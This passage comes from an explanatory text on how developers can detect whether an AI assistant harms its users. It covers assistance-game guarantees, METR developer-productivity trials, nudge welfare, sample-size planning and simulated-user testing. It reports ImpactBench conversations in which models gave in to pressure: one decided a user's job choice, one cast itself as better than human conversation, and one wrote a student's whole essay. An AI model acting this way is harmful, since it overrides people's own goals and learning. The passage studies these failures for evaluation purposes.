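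Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give both the person and the assistant an algorithm to follow. In each round of their assistance game, the person acts, the assistant responds, and both see the shared reward. The algorithms guarantee that the two earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned, minus a shortfall that becomes negligible per round as the number of rounds grows.

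Over T rounds, the total shortfall grows roughly in proportion to T^(3/4), or to T^(1/2) if the person and the assistant agree in advance on a code for signalling changes of strategy. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the average shortfall after 10,000 rounds is 0.1 per round without the code and 0.01 with it. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 63% in every such game, unless two classes of computing problem that most researchers believe are different turn out to be the same.

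These guarantees avoid choice-model errors by specifying how the person behaves. The person must know their preferences in every round, so the guarantees don't cover someone who is still learning what they like. They must also work out a joint strategy from their past preferences and play their part in it, which people don't do for everyday choices like ordering lunch. Their preferences can change over time, but not in response to what the assistant does, which excludes recommenders that shape people's tastes. The assistant also has to observe the true reward, so a rating that flattery can raise isn't enough.

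Even when all of this holds, the guarantee doesn't rule out net harm. Suppose the best pair of strategies would earn 1 per round and the person would earn 0.8 alone. The guarantee would allow earnings to settle at 0.63, leaving the person 0.17 per round worse off than without help.

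## What evidence could reveal the harm before release?

Even a proven guarantee can allow net harm, so developers have to test whether an assistant leaves people worse off. The easiest measures are how well it predicts behaviour, how often people accept its help and whether they feel helped, but a harmful assistant can do well on all three.

An assistant's predictions can become more accurate because the assistant has changed what people do. Before the canteen app orders anything, a prediction of "burger" is right on 70% of days. Once the app pre-orders burgers and the customer eats whatever arrives, the same prediction is right every day, although the average lunch is worth 0.33 less. A designer can learn little from acceptance rates when people are passive, like the Medicare members who stayed in drug plans that suited them badly.

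### Feeling faster while working more slowly

People can also be wrong about whether an assistant is helping them. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found a large error of this kind in a trial of AI coding tools (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The 16 developers in the trial had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers waited until then to decide at random whether to allow AI for each task, so the AI couldn't influence what counted as a task.

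| Who estimated it, and when | Change in task time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists, in advance | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts, in advance | −38% |
| The developers, in advance | −24% |
| The developers, afterwards | −20% |
| Measured in the trial | +19% |

The developers could ignore the AI even on tasks where the researchers allowed it, so anyone who noticed it slowing them down could have stopped using it. The experts also wrongly predicted that the AI would speed the developers up. Like the engineers who predicted savings from smart thermostats, they misjudged what would happen when people used the technology.

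The trial tested AI tools from early 2025, so it is now mainly of historical interest as a measure of such tools. METR began a second trial that August, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain why they don't trust its results. Tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI for the returning developers (with a 95% range from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (from 15% less to 9% more). But some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who did take part held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR therefore thinks the true time savings were probably larger.

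There is good reason to compare people working with and without an assistant before it is released. Once people rely on it, it becomes hard to recruit a group to work without it, and those who agree may be the ones who benefit least from it.

Self-reports can mislead even when people judge their speed correctly. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026 (METR, 2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimates of value were that AI made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question. One reason may be that people use AI to quickly do tasks they wouldn't otherwise have thought worth doing, such as building an interactive dashboard for their data. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains in value.

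### Tests that can find the harm

Each of these tests can detect an error that the easy measures miss.

| Test | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Give people a goal and measure whether they reach it | Wrong inferences about what someone is trying to do | Harm that depends on people's own goals, such as giving in to temptation |
| Change the order, framing or time limit at random | Attention, position or haste mistaken for preference | Which version of the choice shows what people want |
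| Repeat a quick choice after time to reflect | Impulses mistaken for settled preferences | People choosing for who they would like to be |
| Compare with a random group that has no assistant | Net harm, whatever the cause | Why the harm occurred |
| Measure again once the consequences are known | Early approval mistaken for benefit | Consequences that take years to appear |

Behaviour alone can't separate people's goals from how they choose, but testers can get round this by assigning the goal. If a tester asks someone to buy a television with 8K resolution, the tester can check both the assistant's inference and the purchase against that request. The test still needs the right comparison. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave everyone eight hours of active working time to make the same script run faster, and randomly assigned each person one of two Anthropic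 models, Fable 5 or Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because everyone had an AI model, the study shows which model helped more, but not how either compares with working alone.

Randomly changing how options are presented shows how much people's choices depend on things that shouldn't matter. D'Ignazi and colleagues measured position bias by shuffling a list of articles, and Agan and colleagues measured the effect of haste by giving some people less time to choose.

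A test that asks people to repeat a choice needs a control group, because people also change their minds at random. Suppose 100 people quickly pick a film, and 30 of them pick a different one the next day when they have time to think. If 20 of another 100 people, who choose quickly on both days, also switch, only about ten of the 30 switches are due to reflection. The direction of the switches also helps distinguish the two causes, because random switches should roughly cancel out, whereas a correction for haste should move people towards particular kinds of film.

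The comparison with no assistant has to include everyone who received the assistant, even those who stopped using it. Suppose 70 out of 100 people save three minutes a day, while the other 30 lose ten minutes a day and turn the assistant off after a week. Over that week, the group loses an average of 0.9 minutes a day. A company that looks only at people still using the assistant will see an average saving of three minutes a day.

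Testers should also choose the outcome before they start, and count what people give up to achieve it. *The Welfare Effects of Nudges* (Allcott and Kessler, 2019) studied reports that compare a household's energy use with that of other homes. The reports increased social welfare, but the usual way of evaluating them overstated the gain because it ignored significant costs to recipients.

Follow-up measurements need a comparison group, since people also regret some choices they make without an assistant. When the consequences take too long to appear, as with pension advice, testers have to rely on earlier outcomes, such as whether the person can explain what they have bought and what it will cost.

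### When the average moves the right way

An assistant can correct people's average behaviour and still leave them worse off. Allcott, Cohen and colleagues (2025) show this for nudges, which steer people's choices without forbidding anything, in *When Do "Nudges" Increase Welfare?* In their experiments, fuel-economy labels on cars and health labels on sugary drinks reduced purchases of the less efficient cars and the drinks, as intended. But the labels may also have reduced welfare, because the benefit of a nudge depends on whose choices it changes.

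Suppose half of a shop's customers overvalue a sugary drink by $1, and the others value it correctly. A warning label doesn't affect the first group, but it alarms the second group so much that they now undervalue the drink by $1. Sales fall, and the average error falls from 50 cents to zero. But if demand follows a straight line, the loss from a mistake grows with the square of its size. The average squared error rises from (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5 to (1 + 1)/2 = 1, so the label doubles the loss.

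In some markets, a label's average effect doesn't matter. If the supply of a good is fixed, a label that puts everyone off equally lowers the price, and the same people buy the same amount. If the government has set the best possible tax, the tax already corrects for the average mistake. In both cases, a label helps only if it makes people's mistakes more alike.

An app that reduces average screen time could have the same fault as the drinks label. Heavy scrollers might dismiss its reminders, while people who were happy with their phone use feel guilty and cut back. To detect this, testers have to find out beforehand who wants to use their phone less, then check whether they are the ones who cut back.

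A stronger nudge can also turn a gain into a loss. *Identifying Inattention and Active Choice in Incomplete Social Assistance Takeup* (2025) studies families eligible for WIC, an American food programme for women, infants and young children, and separates those who don't pay attention to the programme from those who decide against it. Under one of its two measures of welfare, increasing a nudge towards taking part beyond 5 percentage points does more harm than good, because the loss to the extra participants outweighs the gain from keeping others enrolled. Under the other measure it doesn't, so the result depends on how the researchers value participation.

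### How many people does a test need?

A harmful assistant can pass a well-designed test if too few people take part. Suppose people's typing speeds have a standard deviation of 10 words a minute, and a new autocomplete slows people down by an average of 2. A common approximation for the number of people needed in each group is

n ≈ 16(σ/δ)²

σ is the standard deviation and δ is the difference the tester wants to detect. The factor of 16 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of δ and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. The test therefore needs about 16 × (10/2)² = 400 people with autocomplete and 400 without.

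| People per group | Chance of detecting the slowdown | Chance that the autocomplete group is faster on average | Margin of error, in words a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9% | 26% | ±6.2 |
| 100 | 29% | 8% | ±2.8 |
| 400 | 81% | 0.2% | ±1.4 |

With 20 people in each group, a pilot would probably miss the slowdown, and about a quarter of the time autocomplete would appear to make people faster. Even if both groups typed at the same speed in the pilot, the true effect could still be a slowdown of 6 words a minute. So finding no significant difference is a poor reason to release an assistant. A better rule is to decide in advance how much harm would be tolerable, and release the assistant only if the margin of error rules out anything worse.

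Testing each person both with and without the assistant can greatly reduce the number of people needed. If the change in a person's speed has a standard deviation of 5, the formula becomes 8 × (5/2)² = 50 people in total. The tester should randomise which condition comes first, because people get tired or improve with practice. This design doesn't work if the assistant has a lasting effect, such as changing someone's opinions, because the effect can carry over into the condition without the assistant.

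Harm to a minority is harder to find. If autocomplete slows only the fastest quarter of typists, by 2 words a minute, the average slowdown across all typists is 0.5 words a minute, and detecting it would take 6,400 people per group. A tester who suspected beforehand that autocomplete slows fast typists could recruit only them and need about 400 per group again, if their speeds vary as much as everyone else's.

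A trial that takes many measurements from a few people can still mislead, because those people may not be typical. METR's 2025 trial of AI tools had 246 tasks but only 16 developers. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* reanalyses it, assuming that effects vary between trials as much as they do in medicine and economics. On that assumption, repeated trials could find that developers using the tools take anywhere from 55% less time to 193% more, and the probability that the tools slowed developers down on average is between 66% and 79%.

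### Testing one policy against many choice models

A tester rarely knows which choice model is right, but can check whether an assistance policy would do harm under any of the plausible ones. The table shows this check for three canteen customers, who all order salad on 30% of days without the app. One prefers salad but overlooks it on most days. The other two read the whole menu and prefer burgers, but one of them is easily led and switches half the time when the app recommends a dish they weren't going to order. The figures are changes in average utility compared with no app.

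| Policy | Overlooks the salad | Prefers burgers | Prefers burgers but is easily led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-order burger | −0.33 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Pre-order salad | +0.77 | −0.59 | −0.59 |
| Recommend the salad | +0.49 | 0 | −0.30 |
| Show both dishes side by side | +0.49 | 0 | 0 |

A cautious rule is to reject a policy if at least one plausible choice model predicts net harm. Only the side-by-side menu passes this test. Recommending the salad looked safe when the customer was free to ignore the recommendation, but it fails if some customers follow recommendations against their own preferences.

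The tester can then look for evidence that would rule out one of the models. Suppose the app randomly recommends the salad on some days and the burger on others. A customer who overlooks the salad already notices the burger, so recommending the burger won't affect them, and they will still order salad on 30% of days. The easily led customer will order it on only 15%. If no customers order less salad when the app recommends the burger, the tester can drop the easily led model, and recommending the salad passes.

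The rule depends heavily on which models of people count as plausible. For any helpful policy, someone could invent a person whom it harms, such as a customer who always wants the opposite of what they order. If the tester includes every imaginable person, the only policy that passes is doing nothing. A reasonable standard is to include a model if it fits the recorded behaviour and no other evidence counts against it, though applying this takes judgement. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, the assistant trained for an ε-greedy learner helped every simulated person except the Gittins learner, who follows an optimal strategy. A tester might exclude the Gittins learner because few people could work out that strategy, but would then learn little about how the assistant affects people who already choose very well.

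The rule can also reject policies that would help on average. If the tester thinks there is a 90% chance that the customer overlooks the salad and a 10% chance that they prefer burgers, pre-ordering salad has an expected gain of 0.63, compared with 0.44 for the side-by-side menu. For one customer who can easily cancel, pre-ordering may be worth the risk. But if the percentages are shares of a large group of customers, one in ten will get an unwanted salad every day, even though the average gain is still 0.63.

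### What simulated users can add

Recruiting 800 people for every change to an assistant is expensive, so developers also use simulated users. These are most useful when they depart from ideal behaviour in the ways real people do. For example, the idealised typist in Chitnis and colleagues' work accepts every correct suggestion, but real typists often don't look at the suggestions.

#### A typist with eyes, memory and preferences

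WSTypist, the simulated typist in *Simulating Word Suggestion Usage in Mobile Typing*, has to decide where to look as well as what to type. It can look at the keyboard, the text or the list of suggestions, and each shift of gaze takes 200 milliseconds. It learns whether the right word is on the list only by looking there long enough to read it. Its memory of what it has typed is imperfect, so it sometimes has to check. It also takes time to work out how to spell each syllable, and it misspells rare words more often.

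The typist learns by trial and error to maximise a reward, which it receives at the end of each word:

R = (1 − Eᵃ) − c × T/L + S

E is the proportion of errors left in the word, T is the time taken and L is the word's length. The numbers a and c set how much errors and slowness matter. S is a bonus the typist gets only for picking a suggestion, and represents a person's liking for suggestions apart from any time they save.

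The researchers tuned the simulated typists to match data from people typing on their own phones, including where they looked.

| Average | People | Simulated typists |
|---|---|---|
| Words for which they picked a suggestion | 18% | 19% |
| Words for which they checked the list but picked nothing | 38% | 41% |
| Share of gaze on the suggestion list | 20% | 17% |
| Keystrokes saved | 14% | 15% |
| Words a minute | 42.7 | 38.4 |

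The simulated typists match people closely on most of these measures, though some of the match comes from tuning. Patterns the researchers didn't tune for are better evidence. Like people, the simulated typists used suggestions most for words of about six letters, and sometimes picked a word similar to the one they wanted and then corrected it by hand.

The match may not be close enough to detect a small harm. The simulated typists were about 4 words a minute slower than people, which is twice the slowdown in the sample-size example. They might still predict the difference between two keyboards accurately, but someone would have to check that with real typists. Their speeds also varied less, with a standard deviation of 8.5 words a minute compared with 13.0 for people. A tester who planned a study from the simulated spread would recruit about 290 people per group to detect a slowdown of 2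 words a minute, but would need about 680 based on the human spread.

The researchers then varied the accuracy of the suggestions, meaning how often the right word appears on the list before the typist finishes it. They found the best trade-off at 60% to 70% accuracy. At 80%, the typists picked more suggestions but also checked the list in vain much more often, and their speed fell. The researchers think the typists had come to rely on the list too much and couldn't predict when it would be right. Perfectly accurate suggestions made them clearly faster.

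So a developer who improved the accuracy of suggestions from 70% to 80% could slow people down, even as acceptance rose too. But this result comes from four simulated typists, and nobody has confirmed it with people. Slower typing also doesn't prove that the simulated typists were worse off, since the bonus for picking suggestions may have made up for the lost time. The researchers write that simulations can't replace user studies, and recommend using them to find promising designs early.

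#### Conversations under pressure

Language models can play users in whole conversations. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models this way in 48,540 conversations of up to six turns each. Claude Sonnet 5 played teenagers and adults with a range of problems, and GPT-5.6 Luna judged whether the tested model showed a particular behaviour. The models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the tests for desirable behaviours, and avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1% of the tests for harmful ones. They did worst on learning, where they avoided the harmful behaviour only 16.3% of the time.

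Archiwaranguprok and colleagues describe three conversations in which help went too far. In one, a user was choosing between a secure job with few prospects and an offer that meant moving away from family. GPT-5.6 Terra first helped them compare the two, but when the user grew frustrated and demanded an answer, it told them to turn the offer down. In another, a user felt that their sister hadn't listened to them. Gemini 3.7 Flash at first distinguished its responses from human understanding, but under pressure it called itself a better outlet than "a flawed human conversation". In the third, a student with a deadline asked Claude Sonnet 5 for a thesis statement and an outline. The model first asked for the student's own ideas, then wrote the whole essay.

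In all three conversations, the assistant gave in to the user's immediate demand. If the student wanted to learn, the assistant made a choice-model error by treating the demand as their real preference. But if they only wanted something to hand in, the essay may have served their goal. The simulation can't settle this, because there is no real student who could later pass or fail an exam. There is also no fact about which job would have made the first user happier. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues accept that they measure "behavioral proxies" for the effects on people.

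The conversations are also harsher than ordinary use. The researchers instructed the simulated user to try to make the model fail and to change tactics if an attempt didn't work. Experts on the research team rated 81% of a sample of 86 conversations as somewhat or very realistic, but they also rated 71% as putting significant or extreme pressure on the model. So the failure rates don't measure how often these failures happen in everyday conversations.

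The automated judge agreed with the majority of outside experts in 83.3% of the cases compared, though the experts often disagreed among themselves, especially about whether a model was supporting learning. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna were also among the ten models tested, and both scored near the top. Repeating the tests with a different simulated user and judge would help rule out an unfair advantage for either model, though their scores don't show there was one.

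#### How well do language models stand in for people?

A conversation can seem realistic even if the simulated user's preferences differ from those of real users. In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) compared language models' predictions of what people respond to with what people actually respond to. They collected 1.17 million answers to questions on Zhihu, Quora and Reddit, and ranked each answer by its votes relative to other answers to the same question. They then asked models from four families to write answers aimed at each of four popularity levels.

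When aiming for more popularity, the models added more claims, evidence and step-by-step explanation. Among real answers, emotional appeal and memorable expression were more strongly associated with popularity, while explicit reasoning had a weak negative association. A program trained on the models' answers to predict popularity identified the most popular of four real answers 24% to 26% of the time, about as often as guessing would. A developer who tested an assistant only on model-written answers could therefore learn a consistent rule that fails with real people.

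Showing the models a real answer at the right level as an example reduced the gap, and removing over-explained passages reduced it further, by an average of 54.4%. People preferred these revised answers to comparable real ones in 67.4% of comparisons, even though they more often judged the real ones to be written by humans. Seeming human and appealing to humans are therefore different qualities, and a test of one can't replace a test of the other. (Votes measure popularity, so neither result shows which answers left readers better off.)

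Tests with simulated users can also miss harm because the simulated users are too similar to one another. Huang and colleagues found that leading models underestimate how much people differ. Suppose an assistant saves people an average of 2 minutes a day, with a standard deviation of 4. If the effects follow a bell curve, about 31% of people lose time. A test whose simulated users had the same average but a standard deviation only 60% as large would put that share at 20%.

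#### When the simulator makes the same mistake

The most serious problem arises when the simulator and the assistant are built on the same false assumption. Suppose the canteen's developers build a simulated customer from the order history, using the app's assumption that customers read the whole menu. This simulated customer prefers burgers, so pre-ordering a burger appears to improve their lunch by 0.25 a day. But pre-ordering the burger makes lunch worse by 0.33 for the real customer, who overlooks the salad.

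Language models can introduce this circularity without anyone intending it. Liu and colleagues found that models expected people to choose more rationally than they actually do. If one such model gives advice and another plays the user, the simulated user may reject bad advice that a real person would follow. Even models from two different companies may have learned the same false picture of people from similar text.

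Developers need evidence about people that the assistant's own choice model didn't produce, such as recordings of where customers look on the menu. They can also use the simulator to predict the result of a change, then try the change on people and compare. In the canteen, moving the salad to the top of the menu would be a good test, because the real customer would order it more often and the simulated one would not. A simulator that has passed several tests like this deserves more trust, at least for similar changes. Until then, developers can use it to find policies that might do harm, but shouldn't treat a good result as evidence that a policy is safe.
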